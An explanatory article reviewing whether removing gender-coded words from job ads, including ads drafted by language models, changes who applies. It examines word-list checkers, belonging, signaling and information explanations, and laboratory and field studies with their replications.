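# Does removing gender-coded words from AI-written job ads change who applies?

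## What gender-coded words are and how they are removed from job ads

A gender-coded word is one that people stereotypically associate with men or women, even though it doesn't mention gender. For example, "assertive" and "competitive" are masculine-coded, while "supportive" and "compassionate" are feminine-coded. Since the early 2010s, employers and software vendors have replaced or deleted such words in job ads, mainly the masculine-coded ones, hoping that more women will apply. This practice, called lexical debiasing, changes an ad's vocabulary but not the duties, requirements or terms of the job. Language models now draft many job ads, and employers and vendors edit these drafts in the same way.

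### From stereotypes to word lists

Job ads once stated outright which sex the employer wanted. US newspapers printed separate columns of jobs for men and women, but stopped by 1973, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1973 the psychologists Sandra and Daryl Bem reported that women liked male-dominated jobs better when the same ads appeared in one alphabetical list rather than in columns split by sex. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) asked whether employers still convey the sex of their ideal candidate indirectly, through words that carry a stereotype.

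Psychologists call the two halves of the stereotype agency and communion, terms that go back to David Bakan. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes agency as the pursuit of individuality and one's own goals, and communion as the pursuit of social relationships. Agentic words are therefore about achievement and independence, and communal words are about care and cooperation. People attribute agency more readily to men and communion more readily to women, but this finding about perception doesn't show whether an ad full of agentic words puts any women off.

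To measure such language, Gaucher and colleagues pooled agentic, communal, masculine and feminine trait words from earlier psychological studies into two lists, one with 42 masculine entries and one with 40 feminine entries. Many entries are stems that match any ending, so "compet" covers "compete", "competitive" and "competition". Because the lists come from personality research, they include "greedy", "hostil", "nag" and "whin", which few employers would put in an ad. For the same reason, the entries were selected for their link to a stereotype, before anyone had tested whether a given word changes a reader's decision to apply.

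The researchers then calculated the percentage of words in real ads that came from each list. In 493 Canadian online ads, masculine-coded words made up 0.97 percent of the text for male-dominated jobs such as electrician and 0.70 percent for female-dominated jobs such as bookkeeper. In a 300-word ad, that is roughly three words compared with two. The percentage of feminine-coded words did not differ reliably between the two groups. A second sample of 3,640 ads for student placements showed the same pattern, with masculine-coded words at 1.12 percent for male-dominated fields and 0.91 percent for female-dominated ones. The difference is real but small, and the data cover only how employers write ads, not who applied.

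Mihaljević and colleagues call the 2011 work a landmark because it turned descriptions of traits into words a computer can search for. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests language models on 40 artificial job ads written from the same vocabulary.

### A word-counting checker at work

The best-known free checker is Gender Decoder. Kat Matfield, a product manager in London, wrote it in one weekend after reading a blog post about screening ads by hand, as she told Chief Learning Officer in *Decoding Gender*. The user pastes in an ad, and the program compares each word with the lists. Pope (2016) released a Python package that does this kind of check, so a developer can run it on thousands of ads. Universities recommend Gender Decoder to hiring staff, and the University of Oregon's *What is Gender Decoder for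 Job Ads?* (2019) reprints the tool's lists in full. These are slightly longer than the original lists. The masculine list has gained "battle", "champion", "defend", "driven", "fearless", "fight" and "unreasonab", and the feminine list has gained "agree", "collab", "enthusias", "feel", "inclusive" and "share".

The following invented ad is exactly 100 words long.

> Harbor Ovens is a leading supplier of bakery equipment. We want an ambitious account manager to win new customers in Ohio and western Pennsylvania. You will set your own sales targets, work independently on the road and make quick decisions about discounts. You will also support two junior colleagues and write a monthly report. You need three years of experience in sales, a driver's license and a confident manner on the telephone. The job is full time, and you will travel four days a week. We offer a competitive salary of $52,000,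 a company car and 20 days of paid vacation.

First, the checker compares the beginning of each word with the stems on its list, so "manager" does not match "nag" and "independently" does not match "depend". Six words match the masculine list: "leading", "ambitious", "independently", "decisions", "confident" and "competitive". One word, "support", matches the feminine list. On the scale used by Gaucher and colleagues, the ad scores 6 percent masculine and 1 percent feminine. Its coded words are far denser than those in the real ads they sampled, but its masculine score is below the 8.4 percent average of the masculine ads they wrote for their experiments.

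The larger count then determines the verdict. The Python package has five labels, from strongly feminine through neutral to strongly masculine, and returns "neutral" only when the counts are equal, according to Ji's *Understanding Gender-coded Wording in Job Postings with Word-vectors and BERT*. The Harbor Ovens ad comes out masculine. A newer free tool, Compono's *Gender Decoder for Job Ads*, grades the gap between the counts: one or two words make a "subtle" lean, three to five make the ad "coded", and six or more make it "strongly coded". Compono presents its list as the published one, but the list lacks the stem "decision". The tool would therefore find five masculine-coded words in the Harbor Ovens ad and a gap of four, though the missing stem doesn't change the label.

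The writer now replaces "leading" with "established", "ambitious" with "motivated", "independently" with "alone", "decisions" with "choices" and "confident" with "assured". A second count gives one masculine-coded word, "competitive", and one feminine-coded word, "support", so the ad is rated neutral. The job itself hasn't changed, and the account manager still travels four days a week for $52,000.

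The writer can also reach a neutral verdict by leaving all six masculine-coded words in place and adding a sentence: "We are a warm, honest and committed team, and we trust and understand our people." This adds five feminine-coded words, making six of each, which also counts as neutral. *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation* (Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues, 2022) proposes a refined version of this method, on the grounds that some coded words have no neutral substitute. Its algorithm sorts words into strongly and weakly masculine or feminine groups, then calculates how many from each group would bring the total to zero with little change to the original ad. The method assumes that "warm" offsets "ambitious" for the reader as it does in the total.

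Counting words without regard to context also produces false positives. An imaginary ad for a business analyst might include the line "The analyst will analyze customer complaints and present the analysis to the support team." The masculine stem "analy" matches three times and the feminine stem "support" once, so the sentence leans masculine, although it only names the job, the task and a department. Kanij, Grundy and colleagues (2022), in *A New Approach Towards Ensuring Gender Inclusive SE Job Advertisements*, point out that counting words this way will make practically any ad for a business or systems analyst look biased toward men. Ji ran the Python package over 2,253 ads for data analysts, and it rated 1,687 of them, about 75 percent, as masculine or strongly masculine. Ji did not measure how much of this was due to "analy", but an employer can hardly describe the work without using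 a word with that stem.

Errors occur on the feminine side too. Yanni, in *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, had to exclude the heading "Responsibilities:" from the count because it contains the feminine-coded stem "respon" and would have distorted the results. Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash (2024) note in *Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements* that "competitive" can describe a person, as in a "competitive member" of a team, or pay, as in "competitive remuneration". The one masculine-coded word left in the Harbor Ovens ad is "competitive", used to describe pay.

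### Commercial tools and language models

Commercial writing tools add suggestions and scores to the basic check. According to Mihaljević and colleagues, the software usually reduces words to a standard form, matches them with a dictionary, combines the matches into a rating and proposes replacements of similar meaning, such as "empower" for "strengthen". Each step involves choices, and the four tools they compared often rated the same ads differently.

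Textio, a US vendor, rejects the fixed list. In *Watch your (gender) tone*, the company says it compared the text of millions of ads with their hiring outcomes and found tens of thousands of phrases that shift the ratio of women to men among applicants, including "exhaustive" and "enforcement". In principle this is better than a list of stereotypes, because it starts from applicants' behavior. But a phrase can be common in ads that draw mostly men because the job attracts men anyway, and outsiders cannot check how Textio deals with that. In *MOD: Textio*, a public record of its use of the software, the UK Ministry of Defence (2024) notes that the company tests new models against known hiring outcomes and does not share the results. The ministry requires its recruiting managers to use the tool. They paste in an ad, receive a score out of 100 and can add or remove words to raise it.

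Language models are used to draft job ads, and vendors now sell drafting and correction together. Textio, for example, offers an AI-written first draft and a "gender meter". According to the ministry's record, Textio prompts OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate text and then filters the output with its own scoring system. Other systems ask for the correction in the prompt or have a second model correct the draft.

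### Three kinds of edit

Advice on "inclusive" job ads tends to treat three kinds of change as one. The first is replacing gender-coded words, such as changing "ambitious account manager" to "motivated account manager".

Pronouns and the grammatical form of a word can also mark gender. In an English ad, the edit replaces "policeman" with "police officer" and "he" with "they". Gender marking is more common in languages with grammatical gender, where most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. Employers have traditionally used the masculine form for everyone, such as Spanish "ingeniero" or German "Entwickler", a practice linguists call the generic masculine. A gender-fair form names both genders or neither, as in "ingeniera/o" or "Entwickler:in". Readers can see the difference between "ingeniero" and "ingeniera/o" without knowing any stereotypes, whereas the coding of "ambitious"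 depends on an association they may not share.

The third kind is content change, which alters the facts or conditions in the ad. Harbor Ovens could drop the requirement of three years' experience, offer part-time hours, or say that it particularly welcomes women. Dropping the requirement would give a woman without the experience a reason to apply, which replacing "ambitious" with a synonym could not do.

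Changing the words in a job ad can easily change its content too, as in the paired ads that Gaucher and colleagues wrote for their experiments. The feminine version of the engineering ad is for someone who "collaborates well, in a team environment", and the masculine version is for someone able "to perform individually in a competitive environment". For an administrative assistant, the feminine version lists "a great work/life balance", while the masculine version lists "impressive salaries". The duties are broadly alike, but a reader could reasonably prefer one job for what it offers, so it is worth checking the actual sentences when a study reports an effect of "wording".

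### What studies count as applying

Researchers have measured responses to job ads in several ways, some much closer to an actual application than others. The weakest evidence is rated appeal. Participants read an ad, usually for a job that does not exist, and rate their agreement with statements such as "This job is appealing" or "I think I could enjoy this job". Gaucher and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7. Asking participants how likely they would be to apply comes a little closer. Both methods measure stated interest. An answer commits participants to nothing, and they may like a job without intending to change employers.

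A click on a real ad is behavior, but it may reflect only curiosity, and websites often do not know who clicked. The Swiss job agency Jobchannel compared 280,000 job titles and found that titles with gender-sensitive forms such as "Lehrer/in" (teacher) got considerably more views. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* points out that the agency had no data on the viewers' gender, so the extra views could have come from anyone. An inquiry, such as a request for more details about a job, takes more effort than a click and usually includes the sender's name.

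Completed applications are the outcome employers hope to change when they edit an ad. Management researchers Joyce He and Sonia Kang had application data for 576 ads from a large Canadian company, matched with 32,834 applicants, according to an article for the Rotman School of Management. A hire is an even stronger measure because it shows that an application was serious enough to succeed, but it also depends on the employer's choice among applicants, so a change in hires may have nothing to do with the ad. A strong measure also doesn't make up for a weak study design. Records of real applications can show that ads with fewer masculine-coded words attract more women without showing that the words are the reason.

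Even when a study counts completed applications, its findings depend heavily on how it compares them. Many studies report the female share of applicants, which is the percentage who are women. For example, an ad that draws 40 women and 60 men before the employer rewords it has a female share of 40%.

| | Women | Men | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ad | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Reworded: 20 fewer men apply | 40 | 40 | 50% |
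| Reworded: 20 more women apply | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Reworded: both groups grow by half | 60 | 90 | 40% |

The second and third rows have the same female share, but the rewording brought in additional women in the third row and not in the second. In the last row, 20 more women apply and the share stays the same. The share can also rise when fewer women apply. For example, 30 women and 20 men give a female share of 60 percent. An employer who wants a larger pool of qualified women would read these rows differently from one who wants a balanced shortlist, and both need separate counts of women and men to tell the rows apart.

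## Why wording might change who applies

Researchers who expect wording to change who applies explain the effect in two ways. The belonging explanation is that masculine-coded words suggest a male workplace, and readers who don't identify with it don't apply. The signaling explanation is that readers infer from the wording what kind of employer is hiring. There is also a good reason to expect almost no effect, because readers mostly want to know the duties, requirements and terms. Replacing "ambitious" with "motivated" doesn't change the job and tells them hardly anything about it.

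These explanations lead to different predictions when nearly every employer edits its ads the same way, as they might if they all used similar software.

### Belonging

Gaucher and colleagues proposed the belonging explanation along with their word lists. A woman reads that a company wants someone "competitive" and "dominant". She links those words with men, so she pictures more men in the job. She then expects to fit in less well, so the job appeals to her less, even if she is sure she could do it.

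Masculine-coded words might put women off a job by making them expect not to belong, or simply by making the job sound as if it needs different skills. To compare these explanations, the researchers showed 118 women students one of two ads for a real estate agent. Readers of the masculine version guessed that women held 39 percent of the jobs, against 48 percent for the feminine version. They also expected to fit in less well, but rated their own ability to do the work about the same. Expected fit, but not perceived skill, statistically accounted for part of the masculine version's lower appeal.

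This evidence is weaker than it looks because the students answered the questions about fit and appeal in the same questionnaire, and someone who dislikes a job for any reason may also say she wouldn't fit in. One of the questions about fit was whether the students' values matched the company's, and the answer is as much a judgment of the employer as a feeling about themselves.

Kang and He argue in *A fair hiring hack* that if a masculine image keeps people away because they feel they don't match it, the effect should depend on gender identification, meaning how central being a woman or a man is to someone's sense of self. Women who identify strongly as women should mind masculine-coded words most, but men who identify weakly as men should mind them too. One man in their pilot survey worried about getting along with co-workers who would expect him to be more masculine. Their later experiment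 found roughly this pattern. If removing masculine-coded words attracts these men as well as women, the female share of applicants may not rise.

Readers' sense of belonging depends on the words in the ad they are reading, whatever other employers write. If every company dropped "dominant", no ad would suggest a workplace of men through that word, so the benefit could last. But Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) point out in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* that psychological mechanisms of this sort don't clearly predict what happens as a wording spreads, only that its effect could survive a rule covering every ad.

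### Signaling

Job seekers can't see how a company treats women, but the wording of its ads is evidence if employers who treat women well write differently from the rest. *Language in job advertisements*, an analysis of 28.6 million UK ads, gives some support for reading ads this way. It treats the influence as running in both directions, with ads shaping who joins a workforce and the makeup of the workforce shaping how employers write.

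Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, turn this into a calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. They built it for German job titles such as "Entwickler:in", but the arithmetic works for any wording. Let *p* be the share of employers the reader believes to be inclusive before she sees the ad. Let *a* be the share of inclusive employers who use neutral wording, and *b* the share of other employers who do. After seeing neutral wording, her belief that the employer is inclusive becomes:

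*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

In a hypothetical group of 100 employers, 30 are inclusive. If 60 percent of the inclusive employers and 20 percent of the others use neutral wording, neutral ads come from 18 inclusive employers and 14 others. A reader who sees a neutral ad therefore raises her estimate of the probability that the employer is inclusive from 30 percent to about 56 percent. The remaining 68 employers, 12 of them inclusive, use masculine-coded words, so seeing one of their ads lowers her estimate to about 18 percent.

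Now suppose a drafting tool spreads until 95 percent of inclusive employers and 90 percent of the others use neutral wording. Neutral ads then come from 28.5 inclusive employers and 63 others, so seeing one raises the reader's estimate that the employer is inclusive only from 30 to about 31 percent. Employers treat women the same way as before, but neutral wording no longer helps her much in telling which employers are inclusive.

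Once most employers have removed masculine-coded words from their ads, the few that still use them look just as bad as before. Inclusive employers are half as likely as others to use such words both before the change (40 percent against 80) and after it (5 percent against 10), so in either case a reader who sees them lowers the estimated chance that the employer is inclusive to 18 percent. An employer therefore still has a reason to edit its ads after everyone else has, but doing so only makes it look average.

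#### From belief to application

In the model, a reader applies if her belief that the culture is inclusive is above a threshold, which is lower when the job is attractive in other ways. Readers who don't care whether the culture is inclusive ignore the signal, and Gorny and colleagues use this to explain why men's applications might not change.

Suppose a woman applies only if she thinks the employer is more likely than not to be inclusive. She used to answer neutral ads because she put that chance at 56 percent, but now that employers use the tool, she puts it at 31 percent and doesn't apply. A woman who needs only a 25 percent chance used to apply to just the 32 neutral employers. She now applies to nearly 92, including 63 that are not inclusive, because the tool has removed the masculine-coded words she relied on as a warning.

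Del Carpio and Fujiwara argue that if wording works as a signal, a rule requiring neutral language in every ad would have no effect, because readers would learn nothing new from it. That is right if no employer used neutral language before the rule, since readers' belief then stays at 30 percent. If some employers already used it, applications could rise or fall. Any extra applicants may also be disappointed later. Cheryan and Muragishi (2025), in *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, warn that employees may see an employer as hypocritical if it changes its ads but not its masculine culture.

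#### Why prior beliefs matter

The same wording affects some readers much more than others. The following table repeats the calculation for readers who start out pessimistic, unsure or confident about employers in their field.

| Belief before reading | After neutral wording, while it is uncommon | After neutral wording, once nearly all use it | After masculine-coded wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
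| 30% | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| 90% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

With a threshold of 50 percent, wording changes the decision to apply only in the middle row, because the pessimist applies to none of the ads and the confident reader applies to all of them. With these figures, neutral wording raises a reader's belief most when it starts at about 37 percent.

If wording works as a signal, its effect should therefore differ between occupations. Women may be so sure an IT company is meant for men that changing the job title doesn't change their minds, and they may already expect a marketing department to be welcoming. Gorny and colleagues' field experiment found gains in business and management jobs but not in IT or marketing overall, which fits this prediction. The belonging explanation doesn't predict such a pattern, at least based on Gaucher and colleagues' experiment, in which women liked masculine wording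 less whether the ad was for an engineer or a nurse. But with 96 participants, that experiment could have missed a moderate difference between jobs.

#### What makes wording believable

A signal works only if people who lack the quality it indicates use it less than people who have it. In the economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 theory, they use it less because sending it takes them more effort or money. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply this theory to freelancers who write to employers for work. Able workers find it easier to tailor an application to the job, so they do it more, and employers can reasonably treat a tailored application as a sign of ability.

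Employers can easily swap one adjective for another, so gender-fair wording is informative about an employer only if something else discourages imitators. Gorny and colleagues suggest that attitude does. They asked 178 people with hiring experience to design a job ad, with a possible bonus if someone applied. Participants whose support for gender equality was one standard deviation higher were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose a gender-fair title. The same difference in how strongly they expected the title to attract women was associated with an increase of only about 3 points, compared with about 9 for expecting it to attract men. Strategy therefore plays some part, but a gender-fair title is still evidence about the person who chose it, though much weaker evidence if software inserted it by default.

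A written signal can lose its value quickly. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs, gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters to fit the job post. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the post and whether the worker got a reply fell by 52 percent. The drop appeared within a month, even though only about 17 percent of letters came from the tool (workers could also use ChatGPT), and it also affected letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' track records.

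By analogy, an employer who carefully chooses inclusive wording could lose the benefit long before every competitor uses the same software. Job seekers might turn to things that are harder to copy, such as published pay or part-time hours. Job seekers may take longer to catch on than the employers on Freelancer.com did, because employers who had hired recently reacted most strongly there, and most people look for a job only occasionally.

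### Information

According to the information explanation, a job seeker decides whether to apply based on what the work involves, whether she qualifies, what it pays and when she would have to be there. If so, lexical debiasing should do little, because it deliberately leaves these facts unchanged, and changing the content should do far more. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite an experiment by Coffman and colleagues in which a clearer statement of the required qualifications raised the chance that a qualified woman applied by 28 percentage points, from 6 percent. Researchers who studied online recruitment, in work summarized by MIT Sloan, likewise caution that changing the language alone may not help employers with diversity.

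*What Job Would You Apply To?* (2026) reports a choice experiment with 5,679 people in five Latin American countries. Participants chose between paired ads for the same job. Leaving out the skills made an ad less attractive to both women and men, which suggests that readers wanted that information. Replacing masculine-coded skills with neutral descriptions made both groups about 40 percentage points more likely to choose the ad. If the main reason were that neutral wording made women feel they belonged, the effect should have been larger for women than for men, so the neutral descriptions may just have been clearer. The effect was probably this large mainly because the paired ads described the same job, which left participants few differences besides wording to choose by.

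Replacing a word can change what readers learn about the job, even when the editor intends a synonym. Cheryan and Muragishi give an example from He and Kang's work, where "entrepreneurial spirit" became "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas", which tells readers more about what the person will do. They also note that a company that values collaboration may be asking for "independent" and "competitive" people out of habit. Removing those words would make its ad more accurate, and people who then applied could be responding to the better description of the job.

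Other evidence counts against a pure information explanation. Del Carpio and Fujiwara surveyed 546 women who had trained for technology jobs in Latin America, using invented ads in either generic masculine or gender-neutral language. The neutral version raised the women's ratings of the employer's inclusiveness and work-life balance, but made no real difference to whether they thought they met the requirements. Neither version gave any facts about how the company treats women, so the women were drawing conclusions about the employer from grammar alone, as signaling predicts. Those who saw the neutral version also agreed more strongly that the company was looking for someone like them, which fits belonging equally well.

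### Telling the explanations apart

Belonging and signaling both predict that women's applications will rise after an edit, so a rise would not show which explanation is right. Results for gender-fair forms, which readers can easily see, do not necessarily apply to gender-coded words. When Gaucher and colleagues asked participants what had shaped their impressions of the ads, nobody mentioned the wording. Wording can affect readers' sense of belonging without their noticing it, but it is harder to see how those readers would infer an employer's attitudes from the absence of "ambitious". Signaling could therefore explain the effects of gender-fair forms but little about the effects of lexical debiasing.

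The explanations can also be true together, for different readers or different edits. The tests below show where their predictions differ.

| Test | Belonging | Signaling | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the effect survive when every employer uses the wording? | Probably, because the masculine cue is still gone | No lasting difference between employers, because readers can't tell them apart by wording | Synonyms have little effect at any point; facts about a job stay useful |
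| Does it depend on the occupation? | Not much, on the original evidence | Yes: largest where readers are unsure about employers, small where they are convinced either way | Synonyms do little anywhere; content matters where it affects whether readers qualify or want the job |
| Does it vary with how strongly readers identify with their gender? | Yes: largest for strongly identified women and weakly identified men | Only if identification changes how much they value an inclusive employer | No |
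| Does content move applications more than synonyms do? | Not necessarily; synonyms should have an effect of their own | Yes, if the content is harder to imitate than the wording | Yes, by a wide margin |

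## Laboratory experiments on gender-coded words and attempts to repeat them

The experimental case for removing gender-coded words from job ads began with three experiments that Gaucher and colleagues published in 2011, together with their word lists. In these experiments, students rated fictional jobs. Other researchers have since tested the idea with different employers, different kinds of wording and far more people. Their results depend a good deal on what they changed in the ad and what they asked readers to do.

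### The original experiments

The experiments built on a comparison of real ads, in which Gaucher and colleagues found more masculine-coded words in ads for male-dominated jobs. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations in the online ads and 0.24 in the student placement ads. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. The online ads covered 11 occupations, from plumber (1 percent women) to administrative assistant (97 percent women).

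The researchers reasoned that if employers were just describing their typical worker, ads for female-dominated jobs would contain more feminine-coded words. The ads showed no such difference, so the researchers concluded that masculine wording is one of the ways institutions keep women out of men's jobs, whether or not anyone intends it. The lack of a difference is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The researchers then tested how readers respond.

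The researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of ads for an engineer, a plumber, a nurse, an administrative assistant, a real estate agent and a retail sales manager. Each ad was 70 to 115 words long. In the masculine version, the nurse's employer was "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", and in the feminine version it was "committed to providing top quality health care". In the first two experiments, every participant read six ads, three masculine and three feminine. The researchers swapped the versions for half the participants, so that a general preference for engineering over plumbing wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of wording.

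Participants in the first experiment estimated how many women worked in each job. In the second, a new group rated how appealing the jobs were. The third used only women, each of whom read one version of the real estate ad. The researchers recruited another 73 students, mainly to check whether the masculine ads seemed to demand more skill or training. The ads did not, and the women in this group again preferred the feminine versions.

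| Participants | What they judged | Masculine ads | Feminine ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 women and 15 men | Share of women in the job | 43% | 49% |
| 63 women | Appeal, from 1 to 7 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| 33 men | Appeal, from 1 to 7 | 4.61 | 4.22 |
| 118 women (real estate ad only) | Appeal, from 1 to 7 | 3.86 | 4.34 |
| 36 women from the further group | Appeal, single question | 3.89 | 4.31 |

The women's preference for feminine wording was consistent but modest, at about 0.25 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.4 in the third. When the women in the second experiment ranked the six jobs, masculine wording lowered a job's rank by half a place on average, whereas the engineering and plumbing jobs ranked about 1.4 places below the others. The job itself therefore mattered nearly three times as much as the wording, even though the researchers had packed the ads with coded words.

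The third experiment is the main evidence that belonging, rather than perceived skill, explained the effect. Women rated their expected belonging at 3.71 for the masculine ad and 4.09 for the feminine ad. Their confidence that they could do the job barely differed, at 4.89 and 4.99. However, the estimate of the effect through belonging was imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.01 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the data fit a negligible effect almost as well as a substantial one.

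### Masculine against feminine, but never neutral

Gaucher and colleagues compared masculine ads with feminine ads and didn't test a neutral version. Their masculine ads contained no feminine-coded words, and their feminine ads averaged 6.9 percent feminine-coded words and almost no masculine-coded ones. Women may have disliked the masculine words, liked the feminine words, or both. An employer who replaces "ambitious" with "motivated" removes a masculine-coded word without adding a feminine-coded one, and the experiments can't show whether that alone has any effect.

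Feminine wording may also appeal less to men. In the second experiment, men rated the masculine ads 0.39 points higher than the feminine ones, slightly more than the 0.34 points by which women preferred the feminine ads. With only 33 men, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers described it as a slight preference. The 37 men in the further group showed no reliable preference. If the first result is closer to the truth, an employer who switched from masculine to feminine wording would gain interest from women and lose it from men. The female share of applicants would rise, partly because fewer men applied.

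The ads also contained far more coded words than real ads do. The share of masculine-coded words differed by about 8 percentage points between the masculine and feminine versions, roughly 30 times the difference between real ads for male- and female-dominated jobs. If the effect on appeal is proportional to that share, removing every masculine-coded word from a typical ad for a male-dominated job would raise its appeal to women by about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody knows whether the effect is proportional and the estimate assumes that the masculine words caused all of it.

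Gaucher and colleagues defend the strong wording by arguing that real job seekers read dozens or hundreds of ads, so mild wording in many ads could add up to the same exposure as strong wording in a few. They also found some real ads with as much as 8 percent coded words. The argument is reasonable for the job market as a whole, but if women lose interest in a field after reading 50 slightly masculine ads, an employer who edits one of them removes very little of the cause.

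Gaucher and colleagues were cautious about practical advice. They noted that active job seekers might study an ad's wording closely or apply for everything in their field, and they called for a measure of actual behavior. They also warned that feminine wording could backfire later in hiring. A manager who advertised for a warm, supportive colleague may rate an assertive woman lower for not being nice enough, so the ad could attract more women but leave some of them less likely to get the job.

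### Repeating the coded-word experiments

A direct replication repeats the original study as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with different materials, people or outcomes. A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original finding, but if a conceptual replication fails, the finding may still be true and apply to fewer situations.

Seong and Parker (2023), in *Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups?*, repeated Gaucher and colleagues' study and compared start-ups with established firms. They got the original result for start-ups but not for established firms. They suggest that women respond more strongly to the wording of start-up ads because of "positive expectancy violation", meaning that something turns out better than expected. Presumably women expect start-ups to be masculine, so a feminine-worded ad is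 a pleasant surprise.

This is only a partial success, because no reliable effect appeared for established firms, the setting that matters to most employers. Those firms are probably also the closer match to the original ads, since nurses, plumbers and administrative assistants mostly work for established organizations. The lack of a reliable effect there doesn't prove that wording had no effect. But the original explanation doesn't account for why masculine words would make women feel out of place at a new company and not at an old one. Signaling could explain the difference, because job seekers usually know less about a start-up and so can learn more from the wording of its ads.

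*Sounds like a fit!*, by Hentschel, Braun and colleagues, also supports the belonging explanation, but it studied ads for career development programs instead of jobs. The wording of an ad and the gender of the recruiter both affected women's pursuit of a program, and expected belonging again accounted for the effect. A program is usually a smaller commitment than a new job, so wording may influence the decision more.

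Other researchers have found weaker effects. *What Job Would You Apply To?* summarizes a study by Tang and colleagues (2017), which found that people could detect gender bias in the wording of job ads but that it had only a small effect on their decision to apply. The researchers He and Kang have also tested coded words, both in the laboratory and on a live vacancy.

Small studies with striking results are easier to publish than small studies that find nothing, so the published record may make the effect look larger than it is. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can partly correct for this if it includes unpublished work. In May 2024, Julia Büttner's *Request for Published and Unpublished Studies on the Impact of Gender Cues* asked researchers to send her such work for a meta-analysis. The request covers stereotyped wording, job titles, pronouns, requirements, work-life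 balance, equal opportunity statements and pictures. A single average across such different changes would be of little use to an employer deciding whether to delete "competitive". Coded words need a separate estimate, especially because the most successful replication in this field did not test them.

### Pronouns are a different test

That replication concerns a 2011 study by Stout and Dasgupta, which is easy to confuse with Gaucher and colleagues' work because both came out that year and deal with job descriptions and belonging. Stout and Dasgupta changed pronouns and other words that refer to men. One job description used "he", "him" and "guys" for employees in general, while the other used "he or she", "him or her" and "employees".

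*The impact of gender-exclusive language on women’s anticipated ostracism* (Rosenberger and Claypool, 2023) describes the three original experiments. In the first, 92 women and 72 men imagined looking for a job after graduation and read one of the descriptions. Both sexes thought the male-only version was more sexist. Women who read it also expected their colleagues to exclude them more, felt less motivated and identified less with the job, whereas men who read it felt more motivated.

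For the second experiment, Stout and Dasgupta switched to a mock interview and added a version with no gendered pronouns. Women responded equally well to this neutral version and to "he or she", and better to both than to "he". Removing the male-only language was therefore enough, and mentioning women brought no further benefit. Gaucher and colleagues couldn't draw a similar conclusion about coded words because they had no neutral ad for comparison.

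In the third experiment, Stout and Dasgupta secretly filmed 88 women during the interview. Judges rated each woman's expressions without knowing which language she had heard. The women who heard "he" reacted more and more negatively as the interview went on. Expressions are useful evidence because they are harder to fake than questionnaire answers.

Rosenberger and Claypool repeated the first experiment with women only and reproduced all four results. They registered their predictions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward, and they used the original job descriptions word for word. They calculated that they needed 172 women to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the smallest original effect, and they analyzed answers from 176.

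| Women's ratings, from 1 to 7 | Male-only language | "He or she" | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected exclusion by colleagues | 5.08 | 3.34 | 1.16 |
| How far the description favored men | 6.15 | 3.89 | 2.02 |
| Motivation | 3.63 | 4.65 | 0.73 |
| Identification with the job | 3.31 | 4.71 | 1.13 |

These effects are much larger than the 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations that Gaucher and colleagues reported. The effect on identification is more than twice Stout and Dasgupta's 0.43, although larger replications more often find smaller effects. One possible reason is that generic "he" has become rare, so it stands out more than it did in 2011. Rosenberger and Claypool acknowledge that the unusual wording may also have let some participants guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly. The filmed reactions suggest that guessing can't explain the whole effect,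 but they come from the earlier study.

The replication clearly succeeded, but it tested pronouns and male terms, not coded words. Rosenberger and Claypool mention words like "competitive" as another form of gender-exclusive language that may have similar effects, but they did not test any. The result may not carry over to coded words, because their participants plainly noticed that the description favored men, whereas Gaucher and colleagues' participants never mentioned the wording.

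### Choosing between two ads

*What Job Would You Apply To?* (Diaz, Salas, Piras and Suaya; working paper 2023, journal article 2026) reports a much larger choice experiment. The 5,679 participants were working-age adults in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, and about 70 percent had jobs, so they resemble real applicants more closely than psychology students do. Each participant picked one of six male-dominated occupations, such as electrician or software developer, and then chose between two ads for it on each of nine screens.

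Participants had to choose one ad from each pair, knowing that the ads were fictitious. One ad in the pair named a masculine-coded skill, as in "Company seeks operations supervisor who is assertive", and gave the working hours and location. The other was the same except for one change.

| Change to the ad | Example | Women who chose the changed ad | Men who chose the changed ad |
|---|---|---|---|
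| Describes the skill instead of naming it | "ability to express their opinions clearly and respectfully" | 68% | 67% |
| Leaves out the skill | No mention of "assertive" | 38% | 37% |
| Gives masculine and feminine endings | "Supervisor/a", "asertivo/a" | 67% | 52% |
| Adds a diversity statement | A promise of equal opportunities | 78% | 68% |

Only the first two changes concern gender-coded words. Describing the skill instead of naming it produced the 40-point gain for both sexes. The researchers estimated that leaving the skill out lowered selection by 30 points for women and 33 for men. The description is also clearer than the name, since "assertive" could mean pushy. Because women and men liked the description equally, using it is unlikely to change the female share of applicants.

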